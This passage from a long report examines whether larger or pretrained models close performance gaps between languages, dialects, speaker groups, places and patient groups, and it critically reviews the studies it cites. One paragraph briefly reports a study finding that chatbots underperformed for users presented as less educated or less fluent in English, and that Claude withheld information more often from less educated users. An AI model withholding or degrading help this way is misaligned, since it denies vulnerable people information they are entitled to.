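Developers have improved their models largely by making them bigger and training them on more data. If bigger models also served groups more equally, a clinic that can only write prompts could wait for the next model. Researchers test whether they do by training models that differ in size, data or both, and comparing how fast each group's error falls.

### A law for the ratio of two groups' errors

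A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's error from the resources used to train it, such as the number of weights, amount of data, or number of arithmetic operations (compute). In its usual form, error falls by the same percentage each time compute grows tenfold.

If F is the compute, this means that error = aF^(−b), where a sets the starting level and b the rate of improvement. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, apply the formula to two groups and divide one result by the other. With group 1 as the reference,

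G(F) = a₂F^(−b₂) / a₁F^(−b₁) = gF^d, where g = a₂/a₁ and d = b₁ − b₂.

The ratio of the two errors is therefore also a power law in compute. The ratio falls if d is negative, because group 2 improves faster, and rises if d is positive. Researchers can fit this law without knowing how much data each group supplied, whereas the subgroup loss law of Rolf and colleagues requires those amounts.

In one of the team's series, compute rose a hundredfold. Loss fell from 2.45 to 1.56 on science and mathematics exam questions and from 3.16 to 1.61 on humanities questions. The rate of improvement is log(2.45/1.56) / log(100) = 0.098 for science and 0.146 for the humanities, so d = 0.098 − 0.146 = −0.048. The ratio of humanities loss to science loss starts at 3.16/2.45 = 1.29. The hundredfold increase in compute multiplies it by 100^(−0.048) = 0.80, bringing it to 1.03.

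The formula allows the ratio to pass 1. If the trend continued at the same rate, the subjects would be level after compute roughly doubled again, and the humanities would then pull ahead. The law is best read as a description of the range tested.

The ratio can rise while the absolute gap shrinks, as with the clinic's two recognisers. Held and colleagues prefer the ratio because small differences in loss can mean large differences in what a big model can do.

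### What happened in 255 language models

The team trained 255 language models, 85 on each of three collections of text. CommonPile contains only public-domain and openly licensed material, DCLM Baseline is filtered web text, and Nemotron-CC mixes web text with machine-written rephrasings of it. Training compute ranged from 10^18 to 10^20 operations. The same amount of compute can train a large model on little text or a small one on a lot, so the team tried several combinations at each compute level and fitted its scaling laws to the best ones.

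The gaps between school and university subjects narrowed with all three collections. With CommonPile, the humanities began 29% behind science and mathematics, and every subject ended within 5%. With DCLM Baseline, the humanities began 21% behind and ended 12% behind. The result shows that more compute can close a large gap without anyone trying to, though this gap was between subjects rather than groups of people.

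The team tested the models on the International Corpus of English, which has about a million words from each country, written or spoken by people with at least a high-school education. Loss fell for every variety of English, but at different rates.

| Variety | Change relative to American English for each tenfold increase in compute |
|---|---|
| Canadian | gains 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points |
| Singaporean | gains 0 to 0.1 points |
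| Nigerian | loses 0.3 to 0.8 points |
| Sri Lankan | loses 0.5 to 0.9 points |

The ranges cover the three collections of text. These changes are slow, but they can reverse the order of two groups. In the smallest CommonPile models, Singaporean English was slightly behind Nigerian English. In the largest, it was about 2% behind American English, while Nigerian English was about 5% behind. A developer who tested only the smallest models would have wrongly expected Singaporean English to be the further behind of the two in the largest.

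Across ten varieties, the rate of change relative to American English correlated at 0.82 to 0.84 with the number of English speakers online in each country when the corpus was compiled. Countries with ten times as many speakers had rates about 0.3 to 0.4 points better. The starting level had no clear relation to the number of speakers. These results fit the idea that a group's presence in the training data affects how fast its error falls, but with only ten countries, they are compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.96. Canadian English is also very close to American English, so the number of speakers may partly stand in for linguistic distance.

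Two further series of experiments separated the effect of model size from that of the amount of training text. When Held and colleagues enlarged the model but kept the amount of text fixed, the gaps between varieties widened or narrowed much as before. When they gave more text to a model with a fixed 40 million weights, it improved on all varieties and the gaps hardly changed. They conclude that model size drives the changes in the gaps. But 40 million weights is tiny even for this study, and a larger model might benefit more from extra text in a rare variety.

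Some text is also harder to predict than other text, however good the model. Suppose that loss can never fall below 0.50 for American English and 0.55 for Nigerian English, and that the rest of the loss shrinks from 1.00 to 0.20 for both. The ratio of Nigerian to American English loss then rises from 1.03 to 1.07, although the model has learned equally well from both. The fitted formula has no floor, so it would show a widening gap. Floors probably don't explain everything. If they did, the ratios should also have changed when more text lowered the loss of the 40-million-weight model.

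The study's limited range is a more serious weakness. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight per token (a word or part of one), so 10^20 operations will train a model with a billion weights on about 17 billion tokens. GPT-3, released in 2020, took roughly 3,000 times as many operations. The English test used a corpus from a project that dates from the 1990s, and only the written part, because the American spoken part was unavailable. Edited prose by educated writers probably differs less between countries than everyday speech does. The team checked that loss predicts accuracy on exam questions, including in larger models from other developers. It made no such check for varieties of English, and it acknowledges that little is known about how a model's loss on a text relates to its usefulness for people who write that way.

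### Which languages profit from data in others

If a group has little text of its own, its progress depends on what a model can learn from everyone else's. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, measured this for pairs of languages as part of 774 training runs, with models of 10 million to 8 billion weights. They trained one model on 42 billion tokens of a target language, then trained another on an equal mix of the target and a second language until it reached the same loss. The transfer score is

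(84 billion − tokens the mixed model needed) / 42 billion.

If the mixed model needs 84 billion tokens, half of them in the target language, the score is 0 because the second language has neither helped nor harmed. If it needs 63 billion, the score is 0.5 because the second language has replaced a quarter of the target-language text. If it needs 105 billion, the score is −0.5, a case of negative transfer.

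English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 target languages, and French for 16. Languages with a common script or family helped each other more. Scores averaged −0.23 for pairs with the same script and −0.39 for pairs with different ones, so even languages that shared a script interfered with each other on average. Urdu and Pashto, which have relatively little text online, showed marked negative transfer with every other language in the comparison. The team measured only 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest from other training signals, so individual scores are less certain than the broad pattern.

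Help between languages was often one-sided. Across all pairs, how much language A helped B had almost no correlation with how much B helped A (−0.11), although close relatives such as French and Spanish helped each other about equally. A small language added to serve its speakers may therefore do little for the large languages, or gain little from them.

An earlier scaling law assumed that languages help each other only within a family. *ShapleyLaw* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two models trained on equal amounts of Chinese. Nearly all the remaining text was Spanish for one model and Japanese for the other. The model trained with Japanese was clearly better at Chinese, although Japanese is no more related to Chinese than Spanish is. Japanese does, however, share a great deal of written vocabulary with Chinese. The team also calculated how much text in each of six languages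 reduced the loss on all six. The pattern was nearly identical in models of 50 million and 243 million weights, with a correlation of 0.99 even after leaving out each language's effect on itself, so model size did not change which languages helped which, at least over that small range.

Adding languages to a model also leaves less of its capacity for each one. Longpre and colleagues fitted a scaling law in which one part of the loss depends on the model's size and another on the amount of text in the language. Quadrupling the number of languages raises the first part by about 16% and lowers the second by about 5%, because text in one language helps the model learn others. To keep loss from rising, a developer needs a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total, which is 32% less text per language.

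That calculation treats all languages as equally affected. Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, examined each language separately. They expanded a model from 50 languages to 200 and asked how much more compute it would need to avoid harming the first 50. With 1.92 times the original compute, the average loss on those 50 languages returned to its old level, but 32 of them were still worse off. With 2.32 times the compute, none were. Meeting the no-harm condition therefore took about a fifth more compute than restoring the average, and a developer who tracked only the average would not have known that some languages were still worse off.

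The same study found that mixture-of-experts models reduce the competition. These models contain several alternative versions of some layers, called experts, and send each token through only one of them, so they can store more without more computation per token. Going from 12 languages to 200, with the same amount of text per language, raised loss on the original 12 by 0.080 in an ordinary model and by 0.014 in one with 32 experts. In the largest of these models, the additional languages helped the original 12 early in training and harmed them later. Text in other languages seems to be most useful while a model has seen little of the target language, as expected from the scarcity argument.

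Longpre and colleagues also compared further training of a multilingual pretrained model with training from scratch. For models with 2 billion weights, starting from the pretrained model gave a lower loss until training reached between 144 and 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. After that, training from scratch was better. A language with only a few billion tokens of text could reach that point only by repeating the same text many times, so the gain from pretraining lasts longest where text is scarce. The crossing point also depends on how well the multilingual model was trained.

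### Larger and smaller speech recognisers

The clinic may not be able to run the largest recogniser, so the effects of shrinking a model also matter. Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026), in *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, built recognisers from three sizes of Whisper's encoder, the part that processes sound. They connected each encoder to the same language model through a small trainable network and tested the recognisers on 26,417 recordings of American speakers from seven ethnic groups. Recognition was worst for Black speakers and among the best for Asian speakers.

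| Encoder | Word error, Asian speakers | Word error, Black speakers | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (12 layers) | 17.9% | 36.3% | 18.4 points | 2.0 |
| Medium (24 layers) | 12.5% | 27.0% | 14.5 points | 2.2 |
| Large (32 layers) | 13.7% | 27.2% | 13.5 points | 2.0 |

Going from the small encoder to the large one reduced word error by 9.1 points for Black speakers and by 4.2 points for Asian speakers. This narrowed the gap, but Black speakers still had twice the error rate of Asian speakers. All of the improvement for Black speakers came from small to medium, and their error rose very slightly from medium to large.

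The team then pruned the encoders, which means removing parts of a trained network so that it needs less computation. It removed the top layers two at a time and retrained the small connecting network after each cut. It also repeated the experiment with LoRA, the add-on matrices described earlier, to recover some of the lost accuracy. The results below are word error rates for the large encoder.

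| Group | All layers | 2 removed | 8 removed | 8 removed, with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 13.7% | 13.1% | 26.5% | 22.2% |
| Native Hawaiian | 13.4% | 13.7% | 31.4% | 27.0% |
| Hispanic | 20.0% | 19.2% | 33.9% | 28.6% |
| White | 20.6% | 20.1% | 31.7% | 25.8% |
| Native American | 21.5% | 19.0% | 33.5% | 26.2% |
| Middle Eastern and North African | 23.0% | 22.3% | 37.3% | 30.6% |
| Black | 27.2% | 28.1% | 51.0% | 49.3% |
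| Everyone | 21.6% | 21.1% | 37.6% | 33.0% |

Removing two layers slightly improved the overall result, but Black speakers' error rose by 0.9 points. A developer who looked only at the overall result would have approved the smaller model. The evidence that removing the layers harmed Black speakers is weak, though, because the team trained each version only once. Ginjala and colleagues found that the random seed alone could move Black speakers' error by more than four points in a different recogniser.

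The increase in error from removing more layers is far too large to be noise. With eight layers removed, the gap in error between Black and Asian speakers grew from 13.5 points to 24.5. The ratio of their errors fell slightly, from 1.99 to 1.92, because Asian speakers' error also nearly doubled.

Kolluri and colleagues report that gaps did not clearly widen on a second set of English recordings, from Common Voice. This difference between the two datasets depends partly on the measure. On Common Voice, the ratio between speakers with South Asian and American accents stayed near 1.4, but the gap grew from 4.7 to 7.0 points. Deep cuts therefore widened the gap in both datasets and left the ratio about the same.

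LoRA did not help all groups equally. With ten layers removed, it recovered 8.0 points for Asian speakers but only 3.3 for Black speakers. The team's conclusion that LoRA helps most where the model already performs well does not hold across the full results. With eight layers removed, Middle Eastern and North African speakers had the second-highest error, yet they gained 6.7 points, more than Asian speakers. Black speakers stand out, with a gain of only 1.7 points.

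But with all layers in place, LoRA helped Black and Asian speakers about equally, by 2.8 and 2.6 points. Native Hawaiian speakers did 0.4 points worse with it, which may be chance. The repair used 100 hours of general English recordings and was not aimed at any group. More recordings of Black speakers might have changed the result, as a few extra photos from poorer places did for Wang and Russakovsky, but the team did not test this.

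### Will scale close the gaps?

Researchers once had reason to fear that larger models would harm small groups. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) found that enlarging a model reduced its average error but raised its worst-group error. On Waterbirds, the bird photos used in NH-Fair, a small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, while models large enough to fit every training photo had at least 42.4%. The large models could memorise the exceptions instead of relying on patterns that held for all groups, as the small models had to.

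In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) point out that the earlier experiments gave extra weight to minority examples during training. With ordinary training, they found no harm from size in any setting they tested. As pretrained models got larger, their performance on the worst group improved steadily on Waterbirds and on a test of reasoning about sentences, and stayed about the same on two tasks with photos of faces. Models trained from scratch did not improve with size, so pretraining may make the extra capacity useful.

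This is good evidence against the older fear, but it doesn't show that scale makes models fair. Worst-group error can fall while the gap grows, if the best-served group improves more. Most of the groups were combinations such as "waterbird on land", where the model has to ignore a misleading background. Dialects are a different problem because the model has to learn something new. NH-Fair, which does compare groups of people, found only a weak link between size and fairness.

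The most encouraging results for people with little data come from much larger experiments. In *OWLS*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025) trained speech models of 0.25 to 18 billion weights on up to 360,000 hours of speech in 150 languages. Scaling improved results for dialects and for languages with little data, and they argue that it helps reduce bias. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) instead increased the data, to 100 billion examples of images with text. Scores on common tests centred on Western content levelled off, while scores on tests of cultural diversity kept improving. Gaps can close this way when the better-served group has little room left to improve. The same team found that filtering the data for quality, a common way to raise standard scores, can remove some of this diversity.

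By contrast, Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Is Not Universal* that larger open models protect people better from abusive output overall, but less evenly across demographic groups.

Successive releases of speech recognisers offer a rougher test, since they differ in much more than size. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran 16 recognisers from 2021 to 2025 on eight sets of recordings and compared results for a standard accent with those for the worst-served one. The gap fell significantly over time on only two of the eight sets, and on one of those it grew again with each of the latest releases. With 16 recognisers, only a fairly strong trend would count as significant, so slow progress on the other six is possible. But some releases were far worse than earlier ones for particular speakers. Although Meta's MMS was built to cover more than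 1,000 languages, it made 65 more errors per 100 words than an earlier version of Whisper on one set of English sentences read by speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language.

Scale therefore closes gaps in some cases but not in others. It helps most when the training data already contain what a group needs but a small model lacks the capacity to learn it, as with the humanities questions. It helps less when the data contain little from the group, because a larger model has no additional data to learn from. In the study by Held and colleagues, the varieties that fell behind were those with few speakers online.

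Even there, the gap widens slowly. If Nigerian English kept falling behind American English by 0.3 to 0.8 points for every tenfold increase in compute, the gap would grow by 1.5 to 4 points if compute grew 100,000-fold, even as the loss on Nigerian English kept falling. Nobody has tested whether the trend continues that far. Developers can measure each group's loss on the small models they already train before a large one, and collect more data for the groups whose loss is falling slowest.

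## Audits of released models across languages, speakers, places and patients

An audit tests a finished model on data sorted by group. Auditors can test the models people use, even if the developers keep the training data secret. But without results from an older or local model on the same data, they can measure only the gaps between groups, as with the recognisers tested on psychiatric interviews. They can't tell which group gained more from the new model. Suppose the clinic's new recogniser gets 36% of words wrong for Tangail speakers and 85% for Chittagong speakers. If the old recogniser got 60% and 95% wrong, the Tangail speakers gained more, 24 points against 10. If it got 46% and 99% wrong, the Chittagong speakers gained more, 14 points against 10. An audit of the new recogniser alone would find the same 49-point gap in both cases.

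### Languages

In *DEPART*, Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026) tested seven open language models, with 3.5 to 122 billion weights, on 15 benchmarks in up to 63 languages. Nine benchmarks test knowledge and understanding, and the other six test reasoning, such as arithmetic and common sense.

The team first checked whether the same languages come last in every model. For each benchmark, it ranked the languages by each model's score and calculated Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings from 0 (none) to 1 (identical). W ranged from 0.31 to 0.91, with a median of 0.73. With seven models, the median W corresponds to an average correlation of 0.69 between two models' rankings, using the formula (7W − 1)/6. The order of the languages is therefore fairly stable, and switching models will seldom move a language from the bottom of the ranking to the top.

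Scores also rose with how well a language is represented online.

| Online representation | Average score, understanding | Average score, reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 (lowest) | 43% | 38% |
| Tier 2 | 46% | 50% |
| Tier 3 | 54% | 53% |
| Tier 4 | 54% | 67% |
| Tier 5 (highest) | 68% | 71% |

Scores nearly double from the lowest tier to the highest for reasoning tasks but rise by only 57% for understanding tasks, although the paper says they nearly double for both. No benchmark covers every language, so the tiers contain different mixes of tests. The mix doesn't explain the pattern, because scores still rose at every step when the team put them on a common scale within each benchmark.

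To find out what lies behind these differences, Uppadhyay and colleagues treated each score as a sum:

score = overall average + benchmark effect + language effect + model effect + noise.

The language effects had a standard deviation of 7.8 points for understanding and 8.8 for reasoning. The team then added features of each language, including its script, family, online representation and distance from English in grammar and sound. For understanding, the unexplained standard deviation fell to 3.5 points, so the features account for about 80% of the variance between languages (1 − (3.5/7.8)²). For reasoning, they account for about 92%.

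These percentages are probably too high, because the data cover only about 60 languages and the formula has a separate term for every script and family, which makes it easy to fit the languages in the data. When the team used a different statistical method to predict results for languages it had held back, the predictions were off by about 4 points for understanding and 7 for reasoning.

The best single predictor of a model's score in a language was how closely the model's internal representation of that language resembled its representation of English. Models scored 6.5 points higher on understanding and 9.4 points higher on reasoning in languages one standard deviation closer to English by this measure. Learning a language well may lead a model both to represent it like English and to answer correctly in it, so forcing the representations to be more alike wouldn't necessarily help users.

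Scores varied more between models than between languages. For understanding, the standard deviation between models was 15 points, about twice that between languages. A speaker of a badly served language may therefore gain more from a model that is better overall than from one that performs more evenly across languages. The study didn't include earlier generations of models, so it can't show which languages have gained most over time.

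*Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) compared six families of open models before and after post-training, the stage in which developers teach a pretrained model to follow instructions and give the kinds of answers people prefer. The benchmark has 121,305 pairs of sentences in 101 languages. The sentences in each pair differ in one word form, as in "Many details remain" and "Many details remains". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

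The table shows the average for the largest model in each family. The last column, calculated from these averages, gives the share of accuracy above 50% that was lost.

| Text online, in tokens | Languages | Before | After | Points lost | Share of above-chance accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 million | 36 | 65.3% | 62.5% | 2.8 | 18% |
| 10 million to 1 billion | 20 | 83.2% | 79.0% | 4.2 | 13% |
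| 1 to 100 billion | 38 | 93.9% | 89.9% | 3.9 | 9% |
| Over 100 billion | 7 | 97.9% | 94.5% | 3.3 | 7% |

Chen and Jumelet conclude that post-training reduces performance most in languages with little text. The last column supports this, but those languages lost the fewest points. The growth in errors also contradicts the conclusion, since errors more than doubled in the languages with the most text, from 2.2% to 5.5%, and grew by only 8% in those with the least.

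Individual sentence pairs provide better evidence. After post-training, the largest Gemma 4 model got wrong 8% of the pairs it had previously got right in the languages with the most text, and 25% in those with the least. Some of the earlier correct answers were probably lucky guesses, so Chen and Jumelet compared pairs for which the original model had scored the correct sentence higher by the same margin. The odds of getting such a pair wrong after post-training were still 2.3 to 4.3 times as high in the languages with the least text, and this held in all six families.

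Part of the loss may come from the test itself, because the original models received plain sentences while the post-trained ones received them in a chat format. Accuracy recovered somewhat when Chen and Jumelet added a short introduction in the language being tested, such as the German for "This is a sentence in German", and it recovered most in languages with little text. The lowest tier also includes languages that nobody speaks today, such as Gothic, so its average is a poor guide to how well the models serve people. The study measures unequal losses from post-training, but it can't measure unequal gains from pretraining because every model it compared was pretrained.

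### Speakers and writers

A speech recogniser can fail a group of speakers when it represents the sounds, or later, when it turns them into words. Herron, Rossato and colleagues examined the first stage in six pretrained speech models, including the encoder of a medium-sized Whisper model, in *Identifying and typifying demographic unfairness in phoneme-level embeddings* (2026). Using recordings of 951 English speakers, they trained a simple classifier to identify phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language, from the numbers inside each model.

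The classifier did almost equally well for women and men. Depending on the network, it did 3% to 4% worse for children than for adults, and 4% to 8% worse for the worst-served dialect group than for the best-served one. It did 2% to 3% worse for Black speakers than for white speakers, but only 98 people in the data had a recorded ethnicity.

Herron and colleagues distinguish two ways a network can represent a group's sounds badly. It may consistently place a Latino speaker's *t* in a different spot from other people's, so a classifier trained on the others misclassifies it. Or it may place the sound around the right spot but scatter the examples so widely that they overlap with other sounds. Retraining the classifier on the group's own speech can correct a consistent shift but can't do much about scatter.

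Herron and colleagues trained classifiers on one group at a time. Asian and Latino speakers benefited slightly from a classifier trained on their own group, but training only on children did not help any group, including children. The researchers then measured scatter, the distance between examples of the same sound from the same speaker. Scatter was larger for children than for adults and larger for Black speakers than for white speakers, and the classifier made more errors on the sounds with the most scatter. They conclude that scatter is probably the greater obstacle to fairness.

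This would explain why one popular remedy, training a network to discard information about the speaker before its last layers, failed. The remedy should help if the network shifts each group's sounds in a consistent way, but in these experiments it changed neither the scatter nor the benefit of training on a single group. The pattern was much the same before and after the researchers fine-tuned the networks for speech recognition.

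Some of the scatter may come from the software that marked where each sound began and ended, rather than from the networks. If the software was less precise for children, their sounds would look more scattered than they are. The study also had no older or local recogniser for comparison, so it can explain gaps between groups but not how much each group gained from pretrained models.

People who write to chatbots in a second language may also get worse results. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, collected real requests for help with writing tasks that people had sent to chatbots in Chinese. A language model translated each request into English at different skill levels, from 1 to 4, in content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics such as spelling. The researchers gave 5,000 of these prompts to 34 open models, and another model graded the answers from 1 to 5.

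The answers rarely repeated the spelling and grammar mistakes in the prompts, but prompts with thin content, weak organisation or a limited vocabulary tended to get answers with the same weaknesses. A one-level improvement in one aspect of a prompt was associated with an increase of 0.04 to 0.14 points in answer quality. A model ten times as large scored about 0.21 points higher. If the effect is linear, going from the lowest to the highest level in the most influential aspect would add 0.42 points (3 × 0.14), about as much as making the model a hundred times as large.

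This comparison probably exaggerates the disadvantage of writing in a second language. Content, which has little to do with English, was one of the two most influential aspects, along with mechanics. For the lowest level, the instructions to the translating model called for ideas that were vague, off-topic or too thin to judge, and a vague request will get a poor answer in any language. When Zhou and colleagues compared prompts with similar meanings, better grammar went with worse answers. The grades are also rough, correlating at 0.55 with those of human graders.

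The study used simulated writers and didn't test any earlier generation of chatbots. It also used only English prompts, so it doesn't show whether Chinese speakers would get better answers by writing in Chinese, as many of them could.

A chatbot may also respond differently to people depending on what it is told about them. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) reports that every chatbot it tested did worse for users presented as less educated or less proficient in English. The drop was largest for users presented as both. Foreign users with more formal education fared much better, and Claude withheld information more often from less educated users. One proposed cause is training on human preferences, which may reward less accurate answers to such users. Newer models have since replaced these chatbots. Zhou and colleagues' results don't show whether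 the problem persists, because their study varied how a prompt was written, not what it revealed about its writer.

### Places

Auditors who compare places have no obvious groups to use, because they can divide a map in many ways. *GeoBS* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how much a model's errors cluster geographically. One of its scores uses surprisal, which is higher when randomly placed errors would be less likely to produce the observed pattern.

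Suppose a model labels five photos from each of two towns and gets five of the ten wrong. If errors fell at random, the chance that all five would be in the same town is 2 in 252, or 0.8%, which is a surprisal of −log₂(2/252) = 7 bits. The chance of three errors in one town and two in the other is 79%, a surprisal of 0.3 bits. Other scores compare the errors in each square, ring or slice of an area with those in the whole area. You can't tell from any of these scores who is worse off, since the first would be 7 bits whichever town had all the errors.

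Researchers have used such scores to study location encoders, which turn a photo's coordinates into numbers that a classifier can use, for example to rule out birds that don't live in the region. Wang and colleagues found no strong correlation between accuracy and geographic bias overall, although *Seeing Is Locating* (Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues, 2026) summarises the earlier work as evidence that location encoders increase both together. The results for one set of species photos partly fit that summary. An encoder raised accuracy from 60.2% to 73.5% and the surprisal score from 171 to 255, but three other scores fell.

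Some of the increase is also an artefact, because the surprisal score depends on how many errors a model makes as well as on where they fall. Wongso and colleagues correct for this by shuffling the right and wrong answers among the photos, recalculating the score and subtracting the new score from the original. With this correction, the encoder increased clustering on two sets of species photos, from 40 to 54 and from 23 to 28, but made almost no difference on everyday photos and satellite images. When they combined the same encoder with newer models, accuracy on one set of species photos rose by about 26 points while clustering fell sharply, so the two don't have to rise together.

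These newer models are language models adapted to choose among given labels. Wongso and colleagues tested them on the same photos as older classifiers built for each dataset, which serve as a baseline. On everyday photos, four open models were 63% to 64% accurate, compared with 50% for the older classifier, but their corrected surprisal scores were three to five times as high. If the old errors were spread fairly evenly and the new ones are not, accuracy must have improved more in some places than in others. We can't tell from the scores which places gained most or whether accuracy fell anywhere. On satellite images, the new models were 35% to 43% accurate, compared with 70% for the older classifier.

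Most of the everyday photos come from the United States, so this result is weak evidence about poorer countries. Wongso and colleagues cite studies from 2017 to 2023 that found lower accuracy on photos from lower-income regions, which is consistent with the low scores on the Dollar Street photos.

Models can also make biased assumptions about places. Wongso and colleagues asked six models to rate the intelligence, morality, likability, attractiveness and work ethic of the residents of 2,000 places. An unbiased model would give constant or random ratings, but all six tended to give lower ones where infant mortality was high. On intelligence, five of the six were more biased than GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model. The sixth, GPT-6 Luna, had a bias score near zero because it rated almost every place at about 5 on a scale from 0 to 9.9. Its small deviations from 5 still correlated with infant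 mortality, which could matter if someone used the ratings to rank places.

### Patients and students

Two medical studies compared pretrained models with networks trained from scratch, so they can show how much each group gained from pretraining as well as the gaps between groups. Khan, Afzal and colleagues (2023), in *How Fair are Medical Imaging Foundation Models?*, fine-tuned six pretrained models, three trained on ordinary photos and three on medical images, to detect 14 conditions on chest X-rays. They measured performance by AUC, the chance (out of 100) that a model ranks an image with the condition above one without it. They also made each disease equally common in every group of test patients, which removes one source of misleading gaps.

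Both kinds of pretraining clearly improved overall performance. Medical pretraining improved it more but left wider gaps between groups than pretraining on photos. When Khan and colleagues combined the models of each kind, the medical models had an AUC of 81.6, compared with 80.4 for the photo models. The gap between women and men was 1.4 points for the medical models and 0.8 for the photo models, and the gap between racial groups was 3.1 and 2.9 points, respectively. One medical method produced a wider racial gap than training from scratch.

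Medical pretraining raised the average by 1.2 points and the racial gap by only 0.2, so the worst-served racial group probably did better with it. Results for Black patients could still have got worse, because the photo models performed better than average for them, while the medical models favoured white and Asian patients, who made up 93% of the main dataset.

Khan and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on equal numbers of images from each racial group. All the pretrained models now had smaller racial gaps than the network trained from scratch. The photo models were still fairer than the medical ones in most comparisons, which suggests that some of the difference between them came from pretraining.

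*Does Data-Efficient Generalization Exacerbate Bias in Foundation Models?* (Queiroz, Carlos and colleagues, 2024) studied RETFound, a model pretrained on about 900,000 photographs of the retina, none of them from South America. The researchers fine-tuned it to detect diabetic eye disease in Brazilian patients and compared it with the same type of network trained from scratch. The full training set had about 850 images. The age gap in the table is the difference between the highest and lowest AUC among four age groups.

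| Training data used | AUC, from scratch | AUC, RETFound | Age gap, from scratch | Age gap, RETFound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 65.3 | 91.7 | 22.3 | 7.5 |
| 75% | 63.1 | 86.5 | 34.2 | 16.4 |
| 25% | 60.7 | 68.9 | 8.5 | 24.0 |
| 10% | 56.7 | 53.6 | 7.7 | 8.8 |

With all the data, pretraining helped every age group. RETFound had an AUC of 85 for its worst-served group, while the network trained from scratch never exceeded 60 for its worst-served group. With a quarter of the data, RETFound was still better on average, but its age gap was almost three times as wide as the other network's. With a tenth, RETFound had no advantage, and its age gap was narrow because its AUC was 50, the same as guessing.

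The gain from pretraining therefore grew with the amount of local data, from −3 points to 26, whereas it should have shrunk if the scarcity argument were right. This is probably because even 850 images are far too few to train such a large network from scratch, so the baseline barely improved as data were added. A small network might have been a stronger baseline. The age gaps are also noisy, because there were only about 425 test images across four age groups, and random cuts to the training data may have left hardly any examples from the rarer groups. The gap between women and men didn't follow the same pattern. For RETFound, it was 4.1 points with all the data and less than one point with a quarter of it.

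*Cross-Institutional Transfer Learning for Educational Models* (Gardner, Yu and colleagues, 2023) examined what happens when a university uses models trained at other universities. Privacy rules make it hard for American universities to share student records, so four of them exchanged models instead. Each university trained a simple model to predict whether a first-year student would return the following autumn. For students at one university, the researchers then averaged the predictions of the other three universities' models, without using any local training data. These models are far simpler than the pretrained networks above, but the study includes a model trained on each university's own students, a baseline that most audits lack.

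The averaged predictions were statistically indistinguishable from those of the local model at all four universities. A single outside model was less reliable. To check fairness, Gardner and colleagues divided students by sex and by whether they belonged to an underrepresented minority, then compared AUC across the four groups. They found that using the outside models did not reduce fairness. They also found gaps between the four groups that did not appear when they looked at sex or minority status alone.

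This result is encouraging because the universities were quite different, with between 1,000 and 30,000 students in the training data and return rates from 57% to 98%, but it doesn't prove that the outside models are equally good for everyone. Where 98% of students return, each group contains few who leave, so a moderate loss of accuracy for one group could go unnoticed. All four universities are also in one country and record similar information. Gardner and colleagues cite an earlier study in which models of academic achievement trained on American data did significantly worse in less developed countries. As in the model of hospitals pooling their records, outside data seem to help most when the institutions are alike.

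### Why the same groups come last

The audits are more consistent about which groups the models serve worst than about why. Different language models do poorly in much the same languages, all six speech networks did worse on children's sounds, and all six X-ray models did worse for women. The causes are therefore likely to be things the models share, such as their training data, the difficulty of the task or flaws in the tests.

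Scarce training data is the most obvious possible explanation for these gaps. Scores rise with the amount of text online in a language, but that is only a correlation. Khan and colleagues have stronger evidence because they varied the amount of data. When they added a second collection of X-rays to the smaller one used for pretraining, the model's AUC rose from 80.0 to 81.4, the gap between women and men fell from 1.6 to 1.3 points, and the racial gap fell from 3.1 to 2.8. Scarcity explains the overall results for female patients less convincingly. Women made up 41% of the main dataset, and models pretrained on ordinary photos, which include no X-rays of either sex, also performed worse for them. However, the models did better for women on one condition, fluid around the lungs, although it was about equally common in both sexes.

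Some groups' data may be harder to interpret. Herron and colleagues cite their earlier finding that speech models pretrained on other languages have the same biases as models pretrained on English. That would be surprising if the only problem were a shortage of recordings from certain English speakers. In the language audits, some benchmarks use different questions for different languages, so a low score on those can also mean that the questions were harder.

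Incorrect labels can create a gap even if a model serves both groups equally well. Suppose the answer key to a two-choice test is wrong for 10% of the questions in one language and for none in another. A model that is truly right 90% of the time in both will score 90% in the second but only 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% in the first. The sentence pairs that Chen and Jumelet used came from a program that relied on existing grammatical annotations. If those annotations are less accurate for small languages, the models' true accuracy in these languages is higher than their scores. The university study is less prone to this kind of error because its label was simply whether a student had enrolled again.

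Tokenisation, the division of text into tokens, puts some languages at a disadvantage. A tokeniser designed mainly for English may split a word of another language into many pieces, so the same text takes up more of the model's input and needs more computation. Uppadhyay and colleagues found no clear effect of the number of tokens per word on accuracy when they averaged over their seven models. But the effect on reasoning varied between models by about 6 points in either direction, so a tokeniser can matter much more for some models than for others. Text tokenisation can't explain the gaps in speech encoders or X-ray models, which don't process text.

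These explanations are hard to separate for languages because the same languages often have little text online, an uncommon script and many tokens per word. Uppadhyay and colleagues could explain most of the differences between languages with all the features combined, but they couldn't reliably tell how much each feature contributed. Developers could learn more by changing one thing at a time, for example by training two models that differ only in their tokeniser, or by asking native speakers to correct a test and then rescoring the same model.

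## Models and simulations of decisions that rest on predictions

A prediction usually affects people only when somebody acts on it. Simulating those decisions can show when a gain in accuracy would make anyone better off, though not what people would really do with a model.

### From a score to a person's welfare

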